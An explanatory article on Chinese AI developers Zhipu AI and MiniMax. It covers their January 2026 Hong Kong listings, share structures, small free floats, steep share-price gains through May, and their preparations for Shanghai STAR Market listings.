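# MiniMax and Zhipu AI: from Hong Kong listings toward Shanghai listings in 2026

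## The two companies and the two stock markets

MiniMax and Zhipu AI are Chinese developers of large AI models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and video generators. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax listed there the next day. By the end of May, both were also preparing to sell yuan-denominated shares in Shanghai. Zhipu re-registered for that process in February, and MiniMax signed an agreement with a securities firm on 29 May.

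### A university spin-off and a maker of apps

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Two Tsinghua computer scientists, Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, belong to its controlling shareholder group. The company was established on 11 June 2019, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026), which announced its Shanghai plan. Zhipu listed under the English name Knowledge Atlas Technology. The same announcement proposed the shorter English name it now uses, Z.AI Co., Ltd., while its Chinese name has stayed the same.

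Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu on its Hong Kong offering, called the company China's largest independent developer of general-purpose large models by 2024 revenue, and the second largest overall. The ranking comes from Zhipu's own prospectus.

Zhipu's customers are mostly developers and organizations. Developers can call its GLM models over the internet and pay for what they use, which Zhipu markets as "model as a service". Organizations can instead have Zhipu set up a model on their own machines. The cloud service grew from less than 10% of revenue in 2024 to 26.3% later, according to *两大AI“妖股”，杀回A 股* (2026), an article by the technology outlet GeekPark that Huxiu republished.

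MiniMax has its head office in Shanghai. Its founder, Yan Junjie, is chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer, and was previously a vice president at the research institute of SenseTime, an older Chinese AI company, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts*. Yun Yeyi co-founded the company with him. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* gives the founding year as 2022, the year the first MiniMax text model came out, but the holding company has existed since June 2021.

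Zhipu sells to organizations, while MiniMax has earned most of its money from people using its apps. These include Hailuo AI, which generates video; Talkie, called Xingye in China, which lets users converse with invented characters; and a general assistant, also called MiniMax. Consumer products made up about 71% of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025. About 73% of its 2025 sales came from outside China, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Stock Jumps After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles*.

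The labels "enterprise company" for Zhipu and "consumer company" for MiniMax describe where the two started better than where they were heading. MiniMax also runs an open platform where businesses and developers pay to use its models. By late May 2026 it reported more than a million such customers, five times as many as six months earlier, and roughly 300 million users worldwide. According to GeekPark's article, both companies gained from the spring craze for OpenClaw, a software agent that carries out long tasks and calls a language model many times to do so. Zhipu released a model tuned for that work, and developers took up MiniMax's M2.5 because it was cheap and good at using tools.

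### A mainland company and an offshore one

The legal difference between them is much sharper, and it matters more for a Shanghai listing.

Zhipu is incorporated in mainland China. In March 2025 it became a joint-stock company, the form that Chinese law requires of a company that lists its shares at home. It has two kinds of ordinary share, each with a nominal value of 0.10 yuan. H shares are the Hong Kong-listed shares of a mainland company. Unlisted shares are those that investors paid for in yuan and that do not trade on any exchange. At the end of November 2026 there were 263,059,605 H shares and 224,528,485 unlisted shares (46% of the total), according to Z.AI's *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), the monthly return it files in Hong Kong.

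When Zhipu completes its share issue in Shanghai, all of its unlisted shares will become A shares, which are yuan-denominated shares of a company listed on a mainland exchange. Holders will be able to trade them once their lock-up periods end. On 1 June, more than half of the unlisted shares belonged to the founders and partnerships that control Zhipu. Besides raising money for the company, the listing would therefore give these holders their first public market for most of their stake.

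That group controls Zhipu through an April 2023 agreement, in which five individuals and three partnerships agreed to vote together for as long as any of them holds shares. Together they held just under 30% of the company on 1 June 2026.

MiniMax Group Inc. is a Cayman Islands holding company for a business in China. Its Hong Kong-listed shares are therefore not H shares, although the press often uses "A+H" for both MiniMax's and Zhipu's listing plans. MiniMax also has no unlisted yuan shares that could become A shares. Separate rules govern whether and how an offshore company may list in Shanghai.

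MiniMax also has an unusual voting structure. *Share Capital*, a chapter of its draft prospectus, describes two classes of share. Class A shares, the kind that trade in Hong Kong, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Only Yan and Yun benefit from the Class B shares, and Yan has by far the larger part. According to *Relationship with Our Controlling Shareholders*, from the same draft, Yan's holding vehicles would have 74,102,534 Class B shares and 5,000,000 Class A shares after the listing.

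MiniMax expected to have 305,447,288 shares at listing, of which 81,102,534 would be Class B. With ten votes for each Class B share and one for each other share, the total would be about 1,035 million votes. Yan's vehicles would hold 26% of the shares and cast about 746 million votes, or 72% of the total.

Hong Kong's rules take the extra votes away on five subjects:

- changes to the company's constitution
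- changes to the rights of a class of shares
- the appointment or removal of independent directors
- the appointment or removal of auditors
- a voluntary winding-up

On these matters, each share carries one vote, so Yan's voting power falls from 72% to 26%. The first matter on the list could affect a Shanghai listing. Zhipu has to amend its articles of association for its A-share issue, and if MiniMax's plan requires something similar, Yan will need other shareholders to agree.

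The two founders' ten-vote shares lose their extra votes if the holder dies, leaves the board, becomes incapable of serving as a director, or transfers the shares to someone else, with narrow exceptions.

On all other matters, Yan has firm control. MiniMax had issued more Class A shares by 21 August 2026, but the share counts in its *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) still give Yan about 69% of the votes with 23% of the shares. If Yan sold nothing, the company could issue about 410 million more Class A shares, which is more than its entire share count at that date, before Yan lost the majority. Raising money in Shanghai would therefore do little to weaken the founder's control. Alibaba, the Chinese internet group, held about 11% of MiniMax in August, but all of its shares were Class A. Yicai Global's report of the debut listed Alibaba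 and other large backers among the controlling shareholders. This appears to be a mistake, since the draft prospectus uses the term only for Yan and Yan's vehicles.

### Hong Kong and Shanghai

Most of the differences between the two markets come from their currencies. H shares trade in Hong Kong dollars, which anyone can convert freely. A shares trade in yuan, which the Chinese government lets across the border only through controlled channels.

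Where a company lists largely determines who may buy its shares. Investors from almost anywhere can buy shares in Hong Kong, unless their own governments restrict them. Zhipu's A-share issue is open to strategic investors, the professional institutions that take part in setting the price, and mainland individuals, companies and funds with an account for the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. The exchange has required individuals opening such an account to have at least 500,000 yuan in their accounts and two years of trading experience. Foreign investors can buy A shares only through special programmes.

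Listing approval also works differently in the two markets. In Hong Kong, a company applies to the exchange, which holds a hearing on the application. After the hearing, the company must publish a nearly final version of its prospectus. According to the cover of MiniMax's *Post Hearing Information Pack*, both the exchange and the Securities and Futures Commission, Hong Kong's market regulator, require this. Zhipu and MiniMax both used Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules, a route for specialist technology companies.

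A Shanghai listing involves more stages and a larger role for the state. A securities firm must first prepare the company during a tutoring period. The exchange then reviews the application, and the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the mainland regulator, must register the share issue before the company can sell the shares. Zhipu also needed its existing shareholders to pass a special resolution.

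### Why an A share is not an H share

Once Zhipu has listed in both places, its A shares and H shares will be ordinary shares of one company with the same nominal value, but an owner will not be able to swap one for the other. Some companies with two listings do allow such swaps. Alibaba, for example, trades in New York and Hong Kong, and a holder can turn its American securities into Hong Kong shares, or the reverse, for a fee. If the price rises in one city, traders buy in the other, convert, and sell, which closes the gap within hours.

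Holders cannot convert A shares into H shares, or H shares into A shares, on request. Zhipu's H shares are registered in Hong Kong, while its A shares will be held at China Securities Depository and Clearing, the mainland's central depository. If holders could convert them freely, anyone might buy a share with yuan in Shanghai and sell it for dollars in Hong Kong, taking money out of China without going through its currency controls.

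Shares sometimes change category, but the company must arrange the change and obtain official clearance. Zhipu had about 221 million H shares on 1 June 2026, though its January offering had created only 43 million. The other 178 million must have been older, unlisted shares that the company converted for trading in Hong Kong. The planned conversion of its remaining unlisted shares into A shares is a similar operation, for trading in Shanghai. An investor who buys an H share today gets no right to take part in that conversion.

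A company's A shares and H shares can trade at quite different prices because traders cannot close the gap. A shares have usually been more expensive, sometimes by a wide margin, though the H shares of CATL, the battery maker, have traded above its A shares. Zhipu's price in Hong Kong is therefore only a rough guide to what its shares would fetch in Shanghai.

### Stock Connect

Mainland investors can already buy shares in either company through Stock Connect, which has linked the Hong Kong exchange with Shanghai's since 2014 and Shenzhen's since 2016. Mainland purchases of Hong Kong shares are called southbound trading.

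A mainland investor places an order with an ordinary mainland broker. The mainland exchange passes it to Hong Kong, where it trades alongside everyone else's orders at the same price in Hong Kong dollars. The investor pays in yuan, and the mainland depository holds the shares in Hong Kong on the investor's behalf. When the investor sells, the proceeds return to the mainland as yuan. Because the money never becomes available to spend or invest elsewhere, the scheme can coexist with currency controls. An investor who buys Zhipu this way owns a Hong Kong share, not an A share.

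Individuals using the scheme have also needed 500,000 yuan in their accounts, and there is a daily cap on net purchases. The scheme covers only some Hong Kong-listed companies. They qualify mainly by belonging to the Hang Seng Composite Index, a broad index of the Hong Kong market, though its smaller members must also meet a minimum size. Companies with unequal voting rights, like MiniMax, face extra conditions on size, trading volume and time since listing. On 22 May 2026 the index's compiler announced that it would add both Zhipu and MiniMax, according to GeekPark. H shares can also qualify if their issuer has A shares on a mainland exchange, so a Shanghai listing would give Zhipu a route to eligibility that does not depend on the index.

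Southbound trading, unlike an issue of new shares in Shanghai, also doesn't directly raise money for Zhipu or MiniMax. Mainland investors can use Stock Connect to buy shares that already trade, but not to subscribe to an initial offering, so their money goes to the sellers. Their buying may lift the share price, which makes later fundraising easier. When a company issues new A shares, the buyers' yuan go to the company.

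## The January 2026 offerings and the share gains to 29 May

Zhipu and MiniMax went public at almost the same valuation. Counting every share that each company issued in its offering, Zhipu was worth HK$51.8 billion at its offer price and MiniMax HK$51.7 billion. At the close on 29 May, less than five months later, Zhipu was worth HK$711 billion and MiniMax HK$263 billion. Both had more than doubled their revenue in 2025, but their share prices rose much faster. A large part of the reason is that the offerings left very few shares available to trade.

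### What the companies sold

A company that lists in Hong Kong usually divides its new shares into a small portion for the local public and a larger one for institutions. Before the sale opens, it can promise part of the institutional portion to cornerstone investors. They pay the same offer price as everyone else and accept a lock-up in return for the guaranteed allocation. Zhipu's cornerstone investors agreed to hold their shares for six months.

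The banks that manage the sale can also sell investors up to 15% more shares than the company has offered, which is called over-allotment. If the price falls after the listing, the banks buy shares in the market to cover the extra ones, which supports the price. If the price rises, the company issues the extra shares at the offer price and receives the money. Both companies issued the full 15%.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
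|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Shares sold, before over-allotment | 37,419,500 | about 29.2 million |
| Money raised, before costs | HK$4.35 billion | HK$4.82 billion |
| Over-allotment shares | 5,612,900 | 4,379,600 |
| Money raised including over-allotment | HK$5.00 billion | HK$5.54 billion |
| Cornerstone commitments | HK$2.98 billion from 11 investors | HK$2.72 billion from 14 investors |
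| Public orders as a multiple of shares first set aside | 1,159 | 1,837 |
| First-day close | HK$131.50 (up 13.2%) | about HK$345 (up 109%) |

The terms of Zhipu's offering come from its *發售價及配發結果公告* (2026), which announced the offer price and allotments, and from its notice at the end of the over-allotment period. Some reports put the money raised at HK$4.17 billion, the amount left after about HK$175 million in listing costs. Baker McKenzie, the law firm that advised the underwriters, valued Zhipu at about HK$51 billion on these terms, excluding the over-allotment shares.

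MiniMax enlarged its offering from about 25.4 million shares to 29.2 million, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO*. It also priced the shares at the top of its range, which the Hong Kong data service etnet lists as HK$151 to HK$165. MiniMax's lawyers, Davis Polk, confirm the total of about HK$4.8 billion in *MiniMax Group HK$4.8 billion IPO*. The over-allotment figure is from Tiger Brokers' *MINIMAX-WP (00100) Concludes Price Stabilization Period and Actions*.

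### Why the public orders look so large

Zhipu first set aside 1,871,000 shares, 5% of its offering, for the Hong Kong public. Investors ordered about 2.17 billion shares, or 1,159 times that supply. Because orders exceeded 50 times the supply, the terms of the offering required Zhipu to move shares from the institutional portion to the public one. This raised the public portion to 7,483,900 shares, or 20% of the offering, and orders were 290 times this larger supply.

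Even the figure of 290 times overstates how much money people wanted to invest, because applicants had a reason to order far more shares than they wanted. Zhipu distributed the public shares largely by ballot. An applicant who ordered 100 shares had a 5% chance of getting them, while one who ordered 10,000 shares, for HK$1.16 million, had a 62% chance of getting 100. The 291 applicants who ordered the maximum of 935,500 shares, worth about HK$109 million, each received 1,300.

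Brokers lent much of the money for such orders. KrASIA's *MiniMax IPO oversubscribed 1,209 times* reports that investors used borrowed money to order more than HK$253 billion of MiniMax shares. The multiple in the title covers only these orders. The GeekPark article published on Huxiu gives a final figure of 1,837 times, which suggests that loans funded about two-thirds of all orders.

Institutions were keen on Zhipu too, but less spectacularly so: they ordered about 15 times the shares on offer to them.

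### The cornerstone investors

Zhipu's 11 cornerstone investors took 25,681,600 shares, or 69% of the offering before over-allotment. One fund, JSC International Investment Fund SPC, took 11,985,900 of these, nearly half. The fund was closely associated with an existing minority shareholder, as were two of the smaller cornerstone investors. Together the three took about a third of the offering.

MiniMax's cornerstone investors included Alibaba, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the investment firm IDG and South Korea's Mirae Asset Securities, according to The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax’s IPO* (2026). Dividing their HK$2.72 billion by the offer price gives about 16.5 million shares, or 56% of the enlarged offering. Alibaba and IDG already owned shares in MiniMax.

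Mainland investors could not subscribe to the offerings directly, but some took part in Zhipu's through swaps, in which the Hong Kong arm of a mainland broker buys the shares and passes the gains and losses on to a mainland client. The Chinese investment bank CICC held a small number of Zhipu's cornerstone shares (602,600) this way for clients linked to the fund manager Perseverance.

### The first two days

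Zhipu's debut was weak by the standards of that month. The shares opened about 3% above the offer price, fell below it, and recovered to HK$126 by late morning, up 8.4%, according to Caixin's *China’s Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). They closed at HK$131.50, 13.2% above the offer price, as Cha reported in *China’s AI firm Zhipu climbs in debut, lagging hardware peers*.

CICC, acting for the underwriters, also helped support the price on that first day by buying 722,600 shares at between HK$116.10 and HK$116.20. It made no further purchases, and by 2 February it had sold the same number at between HK$190.70 and HK$262.

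Cha's report for Bloomberg attributed the weak start to investors' preference for chipmakers. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, said that investors found it easier to estimate the market for Chinese hardware and to see government support for it. Developers of language models, by contrast, faced price wars at home and had limited access to advanced chips. Trading up to 8 January partly supported this explanation. Shares in the chipmaker Biren had soared on their debut the week before, but those in another chipmaker, Iluvatar CoreX, rose only 8.4% on the same day as Zhipu's debut.

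MiniMax's debut the next day fits this explanation badly, because MiniMax also develops language models and its shares more than doubled. Yu, in *MiniMax shares double in Hong Kong debut after US$619m IPO*, quoted Steven Leung of the broker UOB Kay Hian, who saw both short-term speculators and long-term institutions among the buyers. Zhipu's shares rose another 21% that day. The Chinese market for language models had not changed overnight, so investors' mood probably mattered more than any settled view of the industry.

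### How to measure the gains

MiniMax closed at HK$840 on 29 May, according to Zhang in *AI firm MiniMax prepares for mainland China listing after shares surge*. That was HK$675 above the offer price of HK$165, a gain of 409%. Reports of a "fourfold gain" or a 400% rise refer to this increase. The closing price was 5.09 times the offer price because it includes the original HK$165 as well as the gain.

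Zhipu closed at HK$1,595 on the same day, a gain of 1,273% on its offer price of HK$116.20. A successful applicant who received 100 shares had paid HK$11,620, before fees, for a holding worth HK$159,500 at that close.

Other figures for Zhipu differ mainly because of rounding and timing. "Twelvefold" is the closing gain of 12.73 with the decimals dropped, and "more than ten times" is a looser description of the same gain. Caixin's *China AI Developer Zhipu Hits Record $112 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported a rise of nearly 1,600%, which is close only to the 1,615% gain at the day's highest price, HK$1,993. A Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore gave 860%, but it appeared earlier in May, when the price must have been around HK$1,115.

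| | Zhipu price | Zhipu gain | MiniMax price | MiniMax gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-day close | HK$131.50 | 13% | about HK$345 | 109% |
| 13 February, day's high | HK$492 | 323% | – | – |
| 18 March, mid-afternoon | HK$748.50 | 544% | HK$1,326 | 704% |
| 29 May, day's high | HK$1,993 | 1,615% | – | – |
| 29 May, close | HK$1,595 | 1,273% | HK$840 | 409% |

Few people could earn the full gains, because hardly anyone got many shares at the offer price. An investor who bought at the end of each stock's first day of trading and held until 29 May made about 143% on MiniMax and more than 1,100% on Zhipu.

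### A very small supply of shares

Free float means the shares that can actually be traded. For Zhipu, it is easy to work out. Chinese law bars everyone who held shares before the listing from selling for a year, and the cornerstone investors had accepted their six-month lock-up. That leaves the shares that Zhipu sold to everyone else:

- 37,419,500 shares in the offering, less 25,681,600 for cornerstone investors, makes 11,737,900.
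- Adding the 5,612,900 over-allotment shares makes 17,350,800.

The Bamboo Works' *From scarcity to execution* gives Zhipu's free float as "about 11.74 million" shares, which leaves out the over-allotment. A better estimate is about 17 million, or 3.9% of Zhipu's 445.8 million shares. That is in line with the 4% that HSBC calculated, according to The Edge Singapore. Investors could trade only about one in thirteen of Zhipu's H shares.

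For MiniMax, the same calculation starts with 29.2 million shares, subtracts 16.5 million for cornerstone investors and adds 4.4 million from over-allotment. That leaves 17.1 million, or 5.5% of the 313.6 million shares in MiniMax's *The Stock Exchange’s Approval of the Company as a Commercial Company*. HSBC's figure was 5%. These estimates are, if anything, too high, because some of the other institutions that bought in January presumably did not intend to sell.

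A simple example shows how such a small float affects the price. Suppose investors want to put another HK$1 billion into Zhipu soon after the listing. At the offer price, that would buy 8.6 million shares, half the free float. If the owners of only a quarter of the float, about 4.3 million shares, are willing to sell, buyers who insist on investing the whole sum will pay an average of about HK$230 a share, roughly twice the offer price. If half of all Zhipu's shares could trade, a quarter of the float would be 56 million shares, and the buyers could get their 8.6 million without pushing the price up much.

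The higher price then determines the market value of the whole company. If a few thousand shares last traded at HK$230, all 446 million are valued at HK$230, including those that holders are not allowed to sell.

Trading in March shows the effect. After Zhipu's share price passed HK$748 on 18 March, etnet recorded a fall of HK$50.50 to HK$692 in one session. Investors had traded 1.37 million shares for HK$956 million. Zhipu's market value fell by HK$22.5 billion, more than 20 times the value of the trades.

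A small float also limits short selling, because there are few shares to borrow. A short seller borrows a share they think is too expensive, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less before returning it. This selling normally holds prices down. *Market Flash on 2513 HK*, by the securities-lending data firm EquiLend, counted 3.2 million Zhipu shares available for lending, of which only 290,000 had not yet been lent. The roughly 2.9 million on loan equalled a sixth of the free float. Short sellers would eventually have to buy shares back, and some might have to do so quickly if the price kept rising. It is unclear how much of the rise came from such purchases.

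The small float has the best evidence behind it of the causes that commentators have proposed. Anyone can check the share counts, and HSBC independently reached similar figures. Zhipu also warned investors in its January allotment announcement that the price could move sharply even if few shares traded, because a small number of holders owned so much of the company.

But the float was just as small on 8 January, when Zhipu's shares barely held their offer price. A small float makes falls larger as well as rises, so it helps to explain the size of the gains, but something else must have brought in the buyers.

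### February and March: new models and higher prices

The largest early jump came in the week ending 13 February. Zhipu's shares rose about 120% to a record HK$492, according to *Zhipu’s 120% surge in HK highlights China’s new AI market favorites* (2026), a Bloomberg story in China Daily. That week Zhipu released GLM-5, a new version of its main language model. GLM-5 ranked first on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis among open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Zhipu also raised the price of its GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, by 30%.

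A price increase can matter more to investors than a benchmark result. Chinese developers had long undercut one another, and many investors doubted that they could ever charge enough to cover their costs. If a company can charge more and keep its customers, that eases the doubt.

Zhipu's shares rose 120% that week, and there is decent evidence that news about Zhipu in particular moved them. MiniMax rose by about 40% over the same days, and the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies in Hong Kong, hardly moved, so a general rally can't explain most of Zhipu's gain. It is harder to tell which news did it, because several possible causes came within days of each other. The bank JPMorgan had named both companies among its top picks, and Zhipu had just hired advisers for its Shanghai listing, which Bloomberg thought "may have" helped. Investors were also waiting for a new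 model from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose release a year earlier had set off a rush into Chinese AI shares.

Zhipu's shares had more than doubled from their offer price before GLM-5 came out. CICC made its last sale of the shares on 2 February, at HK$246.40. Around the time of Zhipu's debut, the analyst Douglas Kim had valued it at HK$223 a share by assuming a price of 100 times annual sales. By mid-February the shares were worth more than twice that and had passed JPMorgan's year-end target of HK$400.

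MiniMax had a new model of its own that month, M2.5. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the cost of running M2.5 at one US dollar an hour when it produces 100 tokens a second. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process and developers pay for. Customers used more than six times as many tokens a day on MiniMax's M2 series of text models in February as in December. Use under its subscription for programmers grew more than tenfold. These usage figures are the company's own, but they are better evidence of demand than a leaderboard ranking because they measure what customers did.

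The share prices kept rising in bursts. Zhipu was up about 20% at some point on 24 February, 10 March and 18 March. On 18 March MiniMax was up 28.4%, at HK$1,326, according to etnet. MiniMax lost the "P" in its stock name the same day. The Hong Kong exchange gives that letter to specialist technology companies with little revenue. Because Zhipu also jumped that afternoon, a common cause seems more likely than the removal of the letter, though the removal may have encouraged some cautious buyers.

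### April and May: results and an index

Zhipu's 2025 results, published on 31 March, showed that revenue had grown by 132%. The GeekPark article reported that in the first quarter of 2026, Zhipu raised the prices it charges developers by a total of 83%, and developers used its models five times as much. If the full price increase had applied to all of that use, spending would have grown about ninefold. By the end of March, Zhipu's annualized recurring revenue (ARR), its current recurring sales projected over a full year, had passed US$250 million.

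These figures give investors a sound reason to pay more for the shares, but they don't determine how much more. At the 29 May close, Zhipu's market value was more than 350 times its ARR, which is a projection. The price rose by about 60% between the March session described above and Bloomberg's count in May. The results came out during that period, along with plenty of other AI news, so they may not explain the whole rise.

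The index changes announced on 22 May also added Zhipu and MiniMax to the Hang Seng Tech Index from 8 June. They would replace the software companies Kingdee and Kingsoft, according to The Standard's *Hang Seng Index constituents to increase by three*. Many funds copy an index, so they have to buy any stock that joins it. Other investors often buy first, hoping to sell to the funds at a higher price.

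Wu, in *Hong Kong’s Hang Seng Tech Index welcomes MiniMax, Zhipu in AI milestone*, cited an April Morgan Stanley report projecting that the two companies could eventually make up 5% to 7% of the index, which would force index funds to buy US$1.25 billion to US$1.75 billion of their shares. But Zhipu joined with a weight of only 0.53% and MiniMax with 0.36%. Morgan Stanley's figures imply about US$250 million of buying per percentage point, so index funds initially needed only about US$130 million of Zhipu and US$90 million of MiniMax. At 29 May prices, that was 4% of Zhipu's free float and 5% of MiniMax's. Purchases on this scale could push up the price of a scarce share for a few days, but they can't justify hundreds of billions of Hong Kong dollars in market value.

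GeekPark, citing Bloomberg, gave a far higher estimate of buying by mainland investors through Stock Connect, at about HK$51 billion for Zhipu and as much as HK$47 billion for MiniMax. Buying on that scale seems unlikely to have been possible soon, because on 29 May Zhipu's entire free float was worth HK$27.7 billion and MiniMax's was worth HK$14.4 billion. Investors could not have bought HK$51 billion of Zhipu's shares unless the lock-ups ended first or the price rose much higher. The estimate may still have influenced the market if enough people believed it and bought early.

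The index changes require index funds to buy the shares. It is reasonable to infer that the announcement drove the shares up in the last week of May. Morgan Stanley had discussed the companies' inclusion in April, so some investors had probably bought before the announcement.

Commentators also pointed to the general enthusiasm for AI. Zhang noted that the Nasdaq-100 and the markets of South Korea and Taiwan all reached records in late May. On 28 May the American developer Anthropic announced that it had raised US$65 billion at a valuation of US$965 billion, which made almost any Chinese competitor look cheap. Such enthusiasm could explain some of the rise in both companies' shares, but it cannot explain why one did so much better than the other.

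### Why Zhipu rose more than MiniMax

For most of the period, Zhipu was not clearly ahead. On the afternoon of 18 March, MiniMax's gain was 704% and Zhipu's was 544%. Between then and 29 May, Zhipu's price more than doubled, while MiniMax's fell by 37%. Any explanation of Zhipu's lead has to account for why it emerged after mid-March.

The free float cannot be the main reason for Zhipu's lead, because neither company's float had changed since the offerings and MiniMax had been ahead for much of that time. Zhipu's smaller float, 3.9% of its shares against MiniMax's 5.5%, probably did make its price more volatile.

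Revenue growth does not explain Zhipu's higher valuation either. MiniMax's sales grew by 159% in 2025, and Zhipu's by 132%. MiniMax's ARR more than doubled in two months to pass US$300 million in late May, so its shares were losing ground just as its recurring sales were growing fastest. Zhipu's ARR was US$250 million at the end of March and may have risen a good deal since. Still, MiniMax was worth little more than a third as much as Zhipu, with ARR of at least a similar order.

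By the end of March, Zhipu had shown that it could charge more. Sun (2026), a commentator on the technology site TMTPost, argued that companies selling to businesses had found it easier to raise prices than those selling to consumers. A business may accept a higher bill if the model saves it more than that in staff time, while someone who talks to an invented character for fun can just stop. About two-thirds of MiniMax's 2025 revenue came from consumer products, so investors who cared about pricing had a reason to prefer Zhipu. The first-quarter figures came out just as the two share prices were moving apart, which is consistent with this explanation.

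This is the most convincing explanation, but it is still an inference. One weakness is that MiniMax was also growing quickly among developers, and M2.5 had succeeded with them partly because it was cheap. Investors may have decided that high prices were a better sign of quality than high use. They may also have bought Zhipu's shares because they were rising.

Expectations of buying by mainland investors may have added to Zhipu's already large lead over MiniMax in the last week of May. Zhipu became eligible for mainland buying through Stock Connect on 8 June, the day it joined the index, while MiniMax still had to satisfy the extra conditions for companies with unequal voting rights.

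### Zhipu's trading on 29 May

On the afternoon of 29 May, Zhipu's shares reached HK$1,993, up 23.2% from the previous day's close of about HK$1,618. The company's market value passed HK$880 billion and briefly exceeded that of Xiaomi, the phone and car maker. Caixin's report that evening placed the record on a Thursday, but 29 May was a Friday, and Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) gives the correct date.

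The price began falling at around 2:30 p.m. and within half an hour had dropped to HK$1,500, a quarter below the peak. It recovered some of the loss and closed at HK$1,595, down only 1.4% on the day.

At its lowest point in that half-hour, Zhipu had lost about HK$220 billion of market value, nearly as much as MiniMax's entire market value. The shares that investors could trade accounted for less than HK$9 billion of that loss. Hong Kong has no general limit on how far a share price can move in a day. On the STAR Market, where Zhipu hopes to list, the usual daily limit of 20% would have stopped the rise before it reached the peak.

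GeekPark gave several reasons for the fall. Early buyers had huge profits to take, and the cornerstone lock-ups were due to end in July, which would make the shares less scarce. Share prices already reflected the index news, excitement over Anthropic's fundraising was fading, and investors were looking again at how little revenue supported the valuation.

Most of these were common knowledge before that afternoon, and most applied to MiniMax as well, yet MiniMax's shares ended the day up 0.4%. A sudden change of opinion about Chinese AI should have hurt both companies. More likely, a few Zhipu shareholders decided to sell at the top and found too few buyers. Because the float was so small, they would not have needed to sell many shares to start the fall, though GeekPark did not identify any sellers.

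## The Shanghai approval process, step by step

MiniMax signed its tutoring agreement on 29 May, which China Daily described as formally launching the process toward a mainland offering. This is true only in a limited sense, because a tutoring agreement is a contract between a company and a securities firm, not an application to list or an approval. At signing, no authority has yet judged whether the company qualifies.

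By early December 2026, Zhipu had completed tutoring and won shareholder approval. MiniMax was still in tutoring as of its latest known progress report, in October. The exchange does not appear to have accepted an application from either company.

| Stage | Who decides | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring filing | Local CSRC office | April 2025, replaced in February 2026 | 29 May 2026 |
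| Tutoring acceptance | Local CSRC office | On the CSRC website by 17 June 2026 | In preparation in October 2026 |
| Board approval | Directors | 1 June 2026 | Preliminary proposal only |
| Shareholder approval | Shareholders | 22 June 2026 | No vote known |
| Application and written questions | Shanghai exchange | No accepted application known | No accepted application known |
| Committee decision | Exchange's listing committee | Not reached | Not reached |
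| Registration | CSRC | Not reached | Not reached |
| Pricing and trading | Company, securities firms and exchange | Not reached | Not reached |

### How tutoring works

The securities firm that does the tutoring usually later sponsors the share issue. After signing the agreement, it files with the CSRC office for the company's home region, which is Beijing for Zhipu and Shanghai for MiniMax. The office checks that the papers are complete, and the CSRC adds the company to a public list on its website. Nobody reviews the business at this point, so the step can be quick. CITIC Securities signed its agreement with MiniMax, and the Shanghai office accepted the filing the same day, according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax更新IPO辅导备案进展* (2026), which the financial site republished from a business newspaper.

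During tutoring, the firm teaches directors, senior managers and large shareholders their duties under mainland securities law. With lawyers and accountants, it also reviews the company's ownership, accounts, contracts and internal controls, and asks the company to fix any problems it finds. It sends regular progress reports to the CSRC office, and the CSRC publishes them. Tutoring normally lasts at least three months.

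Once the firm thinks the company is ready, it asks the office for tutoring acceptance. Officials read the firm's files, may visit the company and interview its managers, and test participants' knowledge of the rules. They check only whether the firm did its job, not whether the company should list. If they are satisfied, they issue a letter confirming that the work is complete. The letter is normally valid for 12 months, and a company that has not applied to an exchange by then must repeat the process.

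Companies seldom fail tutoring publicly. If a problem with the accounts or ownership structure remains unresolved, the securities firm usually delays asking for acceptance and keeps filing progress reports. The company can also change its securities firm or withdraw the filing.

### Zhipu's two filings

Zhipu began this process in April 2025, nine months before it listed in Hong Kong, with a filing to the CSRC's Beijing office. Its tutor was CICC, which later sponsored the Hong Kong offering. Zhipu planned to have its application ready by October 2025 but did not say which mainland exchange it would choose, according to The Star's *China AI unicorn Zhipu eyes IPO filing this year after DeepSeek’s success*. No comparable Chinese start-up had yet begun the process.

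Zhipu did not apply for a mainland listing that autumn. It listed in Hong Kong instead, which iTiger's *AI Firm's Stock Soars 138% in Five Days, A-Share Listing Advances* describes only as an adjustment of the plan. The mainland rules may have been one reason, though Zhipu has not confirmed this. Hong Kong already had a route for specialist technology companies. Shanghai had a route for companies without profits, but did not explain how it would apply to developers of large models until June 2026, when it published the guidelines announced in the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026).

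Zhipu's first filing stayed open through its Hong Kong debut. In February 2026 the company withdrew it and registered a new one that named the STAR Market as the destination and added Guotai Haitong as a second securities firm alongside CICC. Ng, in *Chinese AI app Zhipu plans Shanghai float after soaring 320%*, dates the new filing to Wednesday, 11 February. Ng also notes that the order was unusual, because Chinese companies with two listings have mostly sold shares on the mainland before listing in Hong Kong.

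Zhipu's status on the CSRC website changed to "tutoring acceptance" on 17 June, as 第一财经's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”* (2026) reported that afternoon. The second round of tutoring had taken 126 days, close to the three-month minimum, but CICC could already have done much of the work during the ten months under the first filing.

### MiniMax's filing and its cautious announcement

The CSRC, China's securities regulator, published MiniMax's filing on Saturday 30 May, according to Huxiu. MiniMax announced its plan in Hong Kong the next day. At first, the company had not confirmed where it would list, Zhang reported.

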